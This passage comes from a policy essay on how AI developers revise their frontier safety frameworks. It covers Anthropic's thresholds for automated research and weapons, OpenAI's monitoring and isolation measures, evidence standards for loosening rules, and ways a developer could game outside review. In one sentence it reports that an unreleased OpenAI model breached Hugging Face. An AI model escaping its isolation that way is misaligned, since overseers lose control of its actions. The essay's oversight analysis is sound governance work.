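thezvi has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. The company was still introducing new models in November, but this does not settle the matter, because it may not yet have faced a risk that it considered high enough to stop for. GovAI's worry about other companies is also unresolved. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty in June, but that alone does not show that it was following Anthropic's lead.

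### Conditions for a valid offset

An improvement should count as an offset only if it acts on the same route to harm as the weakened commitment. In the two-layer example, multiplying the failure rates made sense because a dangerous model had to get past both the tests and the filter. Better security on the developer's servers would not have stopped a customer from misusing the model.

The improvement must also be as binding as the commitment it replaces. If a developer replaces something it "will" do with something it "aims" to do, it can later drop the aim without revising the framework, and only the weakening remains.

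For the same reason, the improvement should be in force before the old commitment lapses. Otherwise, the developer will have neither protection in the meantime. Someone outside the team responsible for the change must also be able to check that the improvement is real. For example, the filter's 2% failure rate cannot offset the weakening if it is only the developer's guess.

An improvement that meets all of these conditions must also be large enough to offset the weakening. Even if the better filter met them all, the revised framework would let through 0.6% of dangerous models instead of 0.5%.

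The table applies the conditions to what Anthropic added in version 3.0, as of the date the policy took effect. These additions would have to offset the weakening of the promise to stop until safeguards are adequate.

| Addition | Same route to harm? | Equally binding? | Already in force? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Indirectly: a report does not stop a release | Yes | Yes | Partly, because of redactions |
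| Roadmap | Yes for some goals, such as better security | No | No: the goals were still to be met | Partly: Anthropic grades itself |
| Mandatory external review | Indirectly: reviewers can criticize but not block | Yes | No: Anthropic's models did not yet require it | Yes: reviewers publish their findings |
| Matching competitors' safeguards | Yes | No: Anthropic promises effort, not a result | Only when a competitor has something better | Poorly: outsiders would have to compare costs |

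None of the additions meets every condition, so they do not offset the loss of the pause commitment. All three could also fail together if Anthropic's staff underestimate a danger, because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, writes the report and grades the roadmap. Outside reviewers are the most likely to notice such a mistake, but their review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic has concluded that the model crossed the threshold. The Trust's new power to request a review reduces this problem.

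The Risk Reports expand and improve on the reports they replace. Version 2.0 had introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, with overviews for the public. The Risk Reports cover the same subjects, are just as binding and took effect immediately. They also give the public more to check and include some models that only Anthropic's staff use. A reviewer could accept them as an offset for the loss of the older reports, except for any change in how soon a new model gets a report.

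### Promises that nobody will keep

GovAI's case for version 3.0 suggests an objection: strict conditions on offsets like these might push a developer to keep a promise on paper that it has no intention of honoring. GovAI considers three options for Anthropic if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which is the option GovAI prefers.

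Under these conditions, a developer can still drop a promise, but it cannot present the result as an even exchange. Anthropic could still have argued that the pause commitment was a mistake, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. Most of Karnofsky's defense is of this kind and does not depend on an offset.

There are two problems with the subtler objection that a small improvement should be enough to replace an unreliable promise, because such a promise provides little protection. This standard would make promises easiest to drop for the developers least likely to keep them. And a promise can be useful even if the company would never have carried out its threat to stop. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous content, and thezvi fears that it will invest less in such precautions now that it no longer has to stop without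 them.

Writing an evaluation would not have delayed the revision much. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, 13 months before it took effect.

Anthropic could also have offered more without taking on much more. GovAI suggests setting minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap goals, and requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability. A closer substitute for the pause would be to hold back each significantly more capable model until an outside reviewer had published comments on it. Version 3.0 gives reviewers 30 days, so this might delay a release by about a month. It would still be weaker than waiting for adequate safeguards, because Anthropic could release the model after a bad review.

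## What evidence should justify loosening a commitment

A developer that cannot offset a weakened commitment can still argue that the commitment was miscalibrated, meaning stricter, looser or differently aimed than the risk warrants. Early frameworks probably contain many miscalibrated commitments. But developers can mean four different things by "miscalibrated", and each needs its own evidence.

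### Four meanings of "miscalibrated"

The examples come from the developer that tests its models on simulated utility networks.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold does not track the danger | A model broke into 14 networks, but all 14 share a password that no real utility uses | Models that reach the threshold without being dangerous, or are dangerous without reaching it | A better threshold |
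| The danger is smaller than the developer thought | Utilities have installed manual valves that no hacker can operate | Measurements of the possible harm by people with no stake in the release | Less protection |
| The safeguard does not work | Attackers get past the filter by writing in another language | Trials with and without the safeguard | A better safeguard |
| Compliance costs too much | Specialist testing costs $3 million and delays each release by two weeks | Bills, staff hours and delays | A cheaper way to get the same protection |

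Only the second claim directly supports less protection. A threshold that tracks danger poorly could just as easily be too loose as too strict, and if a safeguard fails, the danger it was meant to address remains.

Developers can also misjudge how large a risk is. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later found it had run contractors' chats without those filters. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it changed its February rating to "low" and concluded that similar problems were more likely than it had assumed. A developer that had loosened a rule because of the first rating would have relied on an estimate it later withdrew.

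The fourth claim is not evidence about risk. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Taken alone, that statement is about how the promise would disadvantage the company. Anthropic also argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe. That argument is about risk, but it needs evidence of how competitors would respond.

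### How sure a developer should be

Let p be the probability that a rule is stricter than the risk warrants. If the developer loosens a rule that was right, the expected cost is H, most of it harm to other people. If it keeps a rule that was too strict, the cost is K, which includes delays, testing bills and benefits that customers miss. Loosening therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and keeping the rule has an expected cost of pK. Loosening is the better choice only if

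(1 − p)H < pK, which is the same as p > H/(H + K).

| H compared with K | Required probability that the rule is too strict |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 80% |
| 20 times as large | 95% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

For example, the utility developer wants to raise its warning level from 10 networks to 14. If the old level was right, the change adds a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, so H is $200 million. If the old level was too strict, keeping it wastes $10 million. The developer should be at least 95% sure that the old level was too strict before raising it.

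In the formula, compliance costs belong in K and do not affect p. If the cost of keeping the rule doubled to $20 million, the required probability would fall only to 91%, and the developer would still need strong evidence about the risk.

K can include harm to safety, such as the rushed tests that Anthropic blamed on its three-month schedule. Anthropic's first-year review gives that argument some support. In it, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, but it did not attribute those gaps to the schedule.

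Nobody can measure p to the nearest percentage point, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which estimate people disagree about. The formula also treats a rule as either right or wrong, although a developer can loosen a rule partway. If experts were 97% sure that a warning level of 11 would be safe but only 60% sure about 14, the developer could move to 11.

As H grows, the required probability approaches 100%, so a reviewer who treated every possible harm as unlimited would never approve any loosening. thezvi wants a much higher bar for rule changes than developers now apply, but he rejects that result. He argues that developers could not risk writing strict rules if they could never relax them.

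Nuclear regulators deal with this by limiting the size of the possible loss. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a licensee uses probabilistic risk assessment to support a change to the basis of its license. The licensee has to show that any increase in risk is small, that the plant keeps its backup layers of protection and enough safety margin, and that it will monitor the effects of the change. It does not have to prove that the old requirement was wrong. AI developers have no accepted risk model for showing that an increase is small, so they have to rely more on evidence that the old rule was wrong.

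### Who sets H

The developer pays most of K but only part of H. Suppose the utility developer expected to lose $20 million of the $200 million through lawsuits and lost customers. If it counted only that loss, it would loosen the rule when it was 67% sure instead of 95%. Its staff could reach that answer honestly, because they see the delays every week and may never see the harm.

The developer should therefore not set H alone. A regulator could publish a ratio of H to K for each type of harm. Until one does, a developer could publish a ratio for each commitment, reviewed by outside experts, when it adopts the commitment and does not yet know which rules will get in its way. Any later reduction in the ratio would be a material change and go through the screening test. The developer knows K better than anyone, but it should support its estimate with records because it has a reason to exaggerate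 K.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic has defined its threshold for automated AI research in three ways this year. The first two definitions are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

| Version | When Anthropic considers the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | A model could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year |
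| 3.1 (April) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| 3.4 (July) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without such help, and further acceleration must seem "likely" |

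Anthropic presented version 3.1 mainly as a clarification. It wrote on its policy page that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, though in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". Two invented cases, with progress measured in points per year, show how much the definition matters. Both assume that AI cannot yet replace the research staff and that the conditions on cause and further acceleration are met.

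| | Other factors sped progress up before AI helped | Other factors are slowing progress down |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in 2018–2024 | 10 | 10 |
| Fastest extended rate without AI's help | 15 | 10 |
| Rate expected now without AI's help | 15 | 7 |
| Actual rate | 24 | 15 |
| Version 3.0 | Met (2.4 times) | Not met (1.5 times) |
| Version 3.1 | Not met (1.6 times) | Met (2.1 times) |
| Version 3.4 | Not met (1.6 times) | Not met (1.5 times) |

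Version 3.1 made the threshold harder to meet in the first case and easier in the second. Version 3.4 then reversed the second effect. The current threshold is looser than February's in the first case and has the same result in the second. The first case is realistic because, according to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025.

A case in which AI tools only offset a slowdown prompted version 3.4. It is a counterexample meant to show that the threshold did not track the danger. A counterexample is suitable evidence for a claim about a definition, but this one depends on the slowdown lasting. If a chip shortage cut the rate of progress from 10 to 7 and then ended, the same AI tools would raise the rate to about 21, and the company would pass the threshold with little warning. Anthropic could guard against this by reporting when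 its models meet the April definition, even if it acts only on the July one.

The change came when it was a close call whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed the threshold.

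Later events count against the suspicion that Anthropic had moved the threshold out of reach. Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and declared it met eight days later. The declaration relied on expected progress, which the policy has allowed since version 3.1. Zinner notes that Anthropic also admitted that it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. That makes a mistaken loosening more harmful, because the company might discover the mistake late.

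The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR's baseline differs from the policy's, but with an interval that wide, nobody could be 95% sure whether the true factor was above or below 2. A developer that must prove danger before adding protections would therefore not add them, while one that must prove safety would.

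### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Version 3.3, of May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The weapon had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

Under the new wording, the model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to use it to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon need only cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

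| What the model does | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the time that a team with its own specialist needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Probably met | Not met |
| Replaces the specialist for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |

The revision is stricter about damage and looser about the kind of help, so it should be flagged as a mixed change. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the new threshold will "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change, but it was published in August, more than two months after the new wording took effect.

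To justify the looser part, Anthropic would need evidence that a shortage of specialists is the main obstacle to these attacks. It could study past weapons programs, or compare how far teams with and without a specialist get using the same AI model. If teams that already have specialists pose much of the danger, the new threshold could miss it. thezvi considers the new scenario a reasonable main concern but worries about looking only at that scenario.

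Anthropic could have avoided most of the problem by keeping the old threshold as an alternative to the new one. At this threshold, the company promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to make recommendations to policymakers. Taking these steps slightly too early would probably do little harm.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have published its new Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the rewrite tightens or loosens the old one. OpenAI announced the rewrite in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" version 2. Axios noted that most of the existing framework dates back to 2023.

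The changes OpenAI had already made were stricter. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model. It also began monitoring all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as the model Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

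These measures are now part of OpenAI's practice, so they are part of the baseline. If the new framework required monitoring only for "higher-risk" training, a reviewer should flag it, even though version 2 may have required less. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. That figure belongs in K and is not evidence that a model needs less monitoring.

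Reviewers should look first at any change to OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards. To loosen that promise, OpenAI might argue that development inside a well-isolated system is safe, and so less dangerous than it had thought. The breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model is evidence against that claim. OpenAI has improved its isolation since then, but it would need to show that outside attackers and its own strongest models had tried to defeat the new controls and failed.

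### What timing shows

A developer learns most about a rule when one of its models approaches the threshold, but that is also when it has the most to gain from changing the rule. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research, and that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped the threshold for that capability. The closest replacement covers models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage.

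Experience had shown that the old threshold was hard to apply, and the new one arguably tracks the danger more closely. Anthropic also had less to gain from the change than the dates suggest, because crossing the old threshold would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models, and it had already voluntarily published a report on sabotage. But a reader who knew only the dates could not tell this case from one in which a company removed a threshold because its model was about to cross it.

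An example with invented numbers shows how a developer's motive can outweigh its knowledge. Before the developer proposes a change, the rule has a 40% chance of being too strict.

| | Far from the threshold | Close to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the developer proposes loosening a rule that is too strict | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that it proposes loosening a rule that is right | 5% | 45% |
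| Chance that the rule is too strict, given the proposal | 89% | 57% |

The developer close to the threshold is better than the distant one at spotting a bad rule, but it is also nine times as likely to propose loosening a sound one. Its proposal is therefore weaker evidence that the rule is wrong. To raise the probability that the rule is too strict to 95%, the distant developer needs further evidence that is about 2.4 times as likely to appear if the rule is too strict as if it is right, while the developer close to the threshold needs evidence that is about 14 times as likely.

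### Getting better evidence

One remedy is to decide what would count as evidence before anyone knows the next model's results. In January, the utility developer could promise to raise its warning level to 12 only if three outside teams, using models that score 10 or 11, all fail to break into a full-size copy of a utility's network. If a model then scores 11 in June, the developer cannot choose an easier test. The developer also needs to set a date for this work, because a general intention is easy to put off. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical in cybersecurity, but did not do so.

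Outsiders can also repeat the analysis. Their reviews can reveal a weak argument even when the company's conclusion is right. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. But the public may still be unable to check the outsiders' conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A second evaluator with the same access would be a better check than a longer public summary.

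A trial period can lower the burden of proof if it reduces the possible harm more than it reduces the savings. The utility developer could try its new warning level for three months with vetted customers only, and stay able to withdraw the model within a day. If that cut H from $200 million to $10 million and K from $10 million to $5 million, the developer would need to be only 67% sure. This would not work if the developer published the model's weights, because it could not withdraw them.

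The developer should apply the old and new warning levels side by side, record every model for which they give different results, and have specialists examine those models. Three months without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the new level is safe, since disasters are unlikely under either level.

Automatic expiry would make the developer reconsider a loosened rule. The rule would lapse after a year, and the old one would come back into force unless the developer renewed the change. Expiry should apply only to loosened rules, because if strict rules also lapsed, a developer could weaken its framework by doing nothing. Renewal could still become a formality, so it should require new evidence, not just the evidence the developer used the first time.

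## Which answers should trigger outside review

A developer that has gathered evidence for loosening a rule still needs someone to judge it, and outside experts have too little time to examine every edit. The proposed test therefore sends each material change down one of four paths:

- Record only: the developer publishes the old and new wording and says whether the rule has become stricter or looser.
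- Publish with reasons: the developer also publishes its full evaluation by the day the change takes effect.
- External review: outsiders publish their findings before the change takes effect, and the developer then decides.
- Approval: the change takes effect only if a body able to refuse it agrees.

Even the lightest path includes a public list of changes, as Zhu recommends, because a developer can explain at length why it revised a framework without saying what changed.

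| Screening question | No | Flag, but the full evaluation clears the change | Yes, and the full evaluation confirms it | Still cannot tell after the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a dangerous capability go undetected, or go undetected for longer? | Record only | Publish with reasons | External review | External review |
| Is the safety buffer thinner? | Record only | Publish with reasons | External review, or approval if a model has already reached the old warning level | External review |
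| Are the required safeguards weaker? | Record only | Publish with reasons | Approval | External review |
| Has the power to decide moved to someone less suited to have it? | Record only | Publish with reasons | Approval | External review |
| Has it become harder to check the decision? | Record only | Publish with reasons | External review | External review |
| Could harm now come about in a way the old framework did not consider? | Record only | Publish with reasons | External review | External review |

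A change that raises several flags takes the strictest path. The rest of the revision can go ahead unless it depends on that change.

A revision that weakens safeguards needs outside approval because safeguards are the last protection against misuse of a dangerous model. The developer bears only part of the risk of misuse, so a critical report might not stop it from making the change. Nuclear licensees need a license amendment to make comparable changes.

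A transfer of decision-making power needs approval because it can make later revisions unnecessary. If the utility developer lets its chief executive waive the 99% filter, nobody has to edit the filter rule to get around it, so there will be no later revision to screen.

External review is enough for changes to testing, because the main need is information. Outsiders can run the old and new tests on the same model and publish the difference.

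The review path for a thinner buffer depends on how the developer's models compare with the old warning level. Suppose the utility developer raises its warning level from 10 networks to 14. If its best model breaks into 6, the developer has time to reconsider after a bad review. If the model breaks into 12, it has already triggered the old warning, and the revision cancels that warning, which may allow the developer to release the model.

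Reduced disclosure goes to external review because a reviewer with the full evidence can judge whether the missing information matters, and the developer can still publish it later. New routes to harm also go to external review because the old framework has no rule to compare them with. If the reviewers find that no existing safeguard covers the new route, the change should then go to approval.

### Why "cannot tell" counts as a flag

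Suppose a reviewer screens 100 changes, 20 of which really do weaken protection. The numbers are invented.

| Reviewer's answer | Changes that weaken protection | Changes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 4 |
| Cannot tell | 6 | 16 |
| No | 2 | 60 |

If only "yes" answers raise a flag, the developer writes 16 evaluations and catches 12 of the 20 weakenings. If "cannot tell" answers also raise a flag, the developer writes 38 evaluations and catches 18 weakenings. At eight hours each, the 22 extra evaluations take 176 hours, or about 29 hours for each of the six additional weakenings caught. That work is worthwhile if even one of the six would have let a dangerous model through.

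The proposed rule also gives developers a reason to write clearly. If unclear changes passed, a developer could avoid evaluation by replacing "99 of 100" with "robust". Under the rule, vague wording creates work, which the developer can often avoid by clarifying the draft.

Doubts that remain after the full evaluation go to outside reviewers, who may be able to resolve them. If the reviewers cannot resolve them either, the change should be handled as if the answer were "yes".

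### Strengthenings and emergencies

A revision that clearly strengthens a rule can take effect at once. Like a clarification, it must pass the counterexample test, so nothing that failed under the old rule may pass under the new one. Lowering the warning level from 10 to 8 qualifies, but replacing one test with a harder one might not, because the old test could catch something the new one misses. Additions must go through the same questions, since a new clause may be an exception.

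Developers might hesitate to tighten a rule if they could never undo the change. If outsiders have already reviewed a warning level of 12, a developer that tries 8 and finds it unworkable should be able to return to 12 by publishing its reasons.

Since developers can tighten rules at any time, they need an emergency route only for changes that loosen them. If the utility developer discovers that its required monitoring software is leaking customers' messages, it should be able to switch the software off that day, even though this weakens a safeguard. Two named officials, one with no responsibility for products, would sign the change, and the developer would announce it within 48 hours.

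The emergency change would expire after 35 days, allowing five to prepare the file and 30 for the review. The old rule would then return unless the change had passed through its normal path. The developer could not renew the emergency change, and a competitor's model release would not justify using this route. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended a similar route for updating the Code itself, to be used "only in very rare and exceptional cases", according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

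### What existing rules require

Existing rules mostly concern what a developer publishes after it has decided to change its framework. California imposes a publication duty of this kind through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes the same duty. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

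| Rule | What the developer must do | Before or after the change? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the modified framework and a justification for any "material modification" | After: within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | After: within 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Include a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted update | After internal approval: within five business days |
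| Anthropic's policy | Get the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publish the new text | Before, or on the day it takes effect |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Present material updates to board bodies and publish a changelog with justifications | Publication after: within 30 days |

The EU deadline runs from when an update is "confirmed", which the Code defines as having received the approvals that the developer's own procedures require. The AI Office might see the text before it takes effect if the developer waits between confirming the update and applying it, but the provision doesn't let the office stop the update. The public may see less, because the Code requires developers to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

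None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to examine a revision before it takes effect. Under Anthropic's policy, external review covers Risk Reports but not changes to the policy.

The state laws don't define "material modification". Zhu found no sign that California's duty had made developers' accounts more complete, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. On his strict reading, the accounts failed to identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it.

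The duty may also not cover the best-known frameworks. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so it could argue that a change to the Preparedness Framework does not trigger the 30-day rule. A regulator might disagree, since OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. The screening test's baseline already includes both kinds of document.

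New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when the developer breaks its own framework. The fines give the developer a reason to follow its framework, but also a reason to change an inconvenient rule before breaking it.

Illinois's law has the same weakness, although it goes further by requiring annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). If a developer has lowered its filter standard from 99% to 95%, an auditor who reads only the current text will test for 95%.

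Developers could make the screening test binding without a new law. California requires a large developer to describe how it updates its framework and to comply with what it has written, so a developer that put the test in its framework would be legally required to follow it. The developer could also make outside review one of the approvals needed before an update counts as "confirmed" under the EU Code. Removing the test later would shift decision-making power and so would require approval.

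The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have overridden new state laws on outside audits and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. It might therefore have blocked a state from requiring outside review of revisions. The revised bill, which had not become law by 4 December, would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The original bill also provided for suspending a model's development or deployment, but that power would not by itself stop a developer from rewriting its framework.

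### The reviewer

The developer should not choose its own reviewers. Anthropic selects them for its Risk Reports after consulting its board, and needs the Trust's approval. It looks for people who know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and excludes teams whose revenue comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies. Those are good criteria, but someone independent should apply them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should approve any private organization that assesses frontier AI. A regulator could keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign two to each revision, and the developer could object to a reviewer only over a conflict of interest.

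If the developer paid reviewers directly, it would be harder for them to meet the EU Code's definition of independence, which rules out financial dependence on the company. Under New York's law, large developers will share the cost of the state office that administers it. A similar fund could instead pay reviewers a fixed daily rate whatever they conclude. That would not remove every risk of capture, but no single developer could reward a favorable review with more work.

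Reviewers need unredacted copies of the draft, the list of changes, the full evaluations and the underlying test results. Illinois sets a useful standard. According to Wilson Sonsini, auditors there must receive all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. At least one reviewer should read the whole file.

Some outsiders may soon know a company's practices before a review begins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. These evaluators could tell a reviewer whether a proposed rule matches what staff already do. But they should not be the only reviewers, because they may have helped shape those practices.

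Thirty days from receipt of a complete file is a reasonable deadline, and it matches the one in Anthropic's policy. If the reviewers are late, the developer could proceed on the external-review path after saying publicly that the review is unfinished. On the approval path, the developer would still have to wait for the reviewers' approval.

The reviewers should publish their report before the change takes effect, leaving out only confidential details. The EU Code allows a developer to delay publication of certain outside evaluators' findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. For a framework revision, such a delay could hold back criticism until after the new rule was in use.

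Reviewers on the external-review path could send a change to the approval body if they found that it weakened safeguards or shifted decision-making power, even if the developer had classified it differently. Otherwise, the developer could avoid approval by how it answered the screening questions. The reviewers could not block a change themselves.

A regulator would be the best approval body, because its staff do not benefit from releasing the model. It would need enough experts to make decisions on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's federal policy proposals, arguing that they read as a list of obligations but are really a sequence "with unstated prerequisites".

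Until a regulator has this power, companies could use bodies they already have. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can reverse the company's decisions, so it could approve changes to the framework. Anthropic's Trust now has only a right to be consulted on changes that reach the approval path, and Anthropic could give it a veto over them. These bodies are less independent than a regulator, but they could start reviewing changes with the next revision.

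### How much work the test would create

Anthropic's revisions are useful to compare because they differ so much in size. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0: Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Only 9 of the 69 old commitments survived without a material change. The next revision, to version 3.1, had five material changes.

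The estimate below uses those counts, but the hours are assumptions. Two people each spend half an hour screening a change. A full evaluation takes eight hours, and outside review or approval takes another 24. The flagged changes are the 56 in the large revision that weakened, removed or relocated commitments, and all five in the small one. Half of the flagged changes, rounded up, need outside review or approval.

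| | Version 2.2 to 3.0 | Version 3.0 to 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes | 86 | 5 |
| Hours of screening | 86 | 5 |
| Full evaluations | 56 | 5 |
| Hours of full evaluation | 448 | 40 |
| Changes that go to outsiders | 28 | 3 |
| Hours of outside review or approval | 672 | 72 |
| Total hours | 1,206 | 117 |

If ten of the additions in the large revision were also flagged and half of those needed outside review, the total would rise by 200 hours. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026. If the last three were each as small as version 3.1, the whole series would have taken about 1,670 hours, less than one person's working year. A company of Anthropic's size can spare that much staff time.

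Finding enough outsiders would be harder. To finish the large revision in 30 days, about four of them would have to work on it full time, and several developers might revise their frameworks in the same month. Illinois faces a similar shortage. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the state's audit requirement does not start until 2028, which gives people time to build the necessary expertise. A test for revisions could also start with outside review only for the questions about safeguards and decision-making power, and add the others as more reviewers become available.

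### The cost of false alarms

In the large revision, the developer would spend 224 hours evaluating the 28 changes that turned out not to need outside review. That is less than a fifth of the total, and some of the work would still help explain the changes to the public.

A greater danger is that developers stop improving their frameworks. Suppose the utility developer's engineers design a better hacking test and want to drop an obsolete one. If the whole edit has to wait a month, they may leave the text alone, much as some nuclear licensees withdrew beneficial changes. The developer then either keeps using the worse test or quietly adopts the better one and leaves the framework inaccurate.

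Separating the changes avoids most of this drawback. The new test can start immediately, while the old one stays in use until someone has evaluated removing it. Running both for a month takes some computing time but also produces the comparison needed for that evaluation.

California and New York require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate". Developers that sign the EU Code must keep theirs "at least state-of-the-art". A developer could still meet these duties with minor edits, so the test has to make worthwhile changes easy.

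Sub-questions whose flags are rarely confirmed could be narrowed. Each developer could publish how many flags each sub-question raised and how many of them the full evaluation confirmed. If a sub-question had raised 40 flags and none were confirmed, it would be a candidate for narrowing, but outside reviewers should first re-examine a sample of the cleared changes in case the evaluations were too lenient. Even if every evaluation was right, zero out of 40 is statistically compatible with a true confirmation rate of up to about 7%. That may be low enough to justify narrowing a question about who can read a report, but not one about whether a filter still blocks attacks.

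## How a developer could game the test

A developer games the test if it arranges a change so that it gets less scrutiny than its effect warrants. It could do this when it writes the framework, when it lists the changes, or when it gives the first answers to the screening questions. The table lists eleven ways to do this in the order they would arise in the test, with examples from the developer that tests its models on simulated utility networks.

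| Tactic | Example | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with vague commitments | The first framework promises only a "robust" filter | Publish an example of a breach for each commitment | About an hour per commitment |
| Change practice or interpretation, not text | "Specialist testing" shrinks from two weeks to two days | Publish a signed yearly statement of practice | Someone has to check it |
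| Loosen in small steps | The warning level goes from 10 to 12, 14 and 16 | Compare with the last text that outsiders reviewed | The developer must defend old changes again |
| Move a commitment elsewhere | The filter standard becomes a recommendation | Count it as weakened unless it is still public, binding and screened | More documents to screen |
| Bury a material edit | One new number appears among 80 corrections | List weakenings first and trivial edits separately | Little |
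| Call a change a clarification | "Each model" becomes "each new model" | Have someone else look for a counterexample | A second reader |
| Let the author answer | The engineer who wants a cheaper filter judges it no weaker | Have outsiders re-screen a sample | Outside experts' time |
| Bundle a weakening with improvements | A better filter arrives with a higher warning level | Ignore improvements during screening | More full evaluations |
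| Choose friendly reviewers | The developer hires a former colleague | Let a regulator assign reviewers | Less choice of expertise |
| Invoke the emergency route | The developer declares its filter faulty just before a launch | Allow no new releases under an emergency change | A real fault may delay a launch |
| Revise the test | The developer drops the question that raises most flags | Apply the old test to the change and require approval | Slower repairs |

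No developer appears to use such a test, so there are no known cases of one being gamed. Several framework revisions and one nuclear case resemble these tactics, but that does not show that the company meant to avoid scrutiny.

### Before a revision

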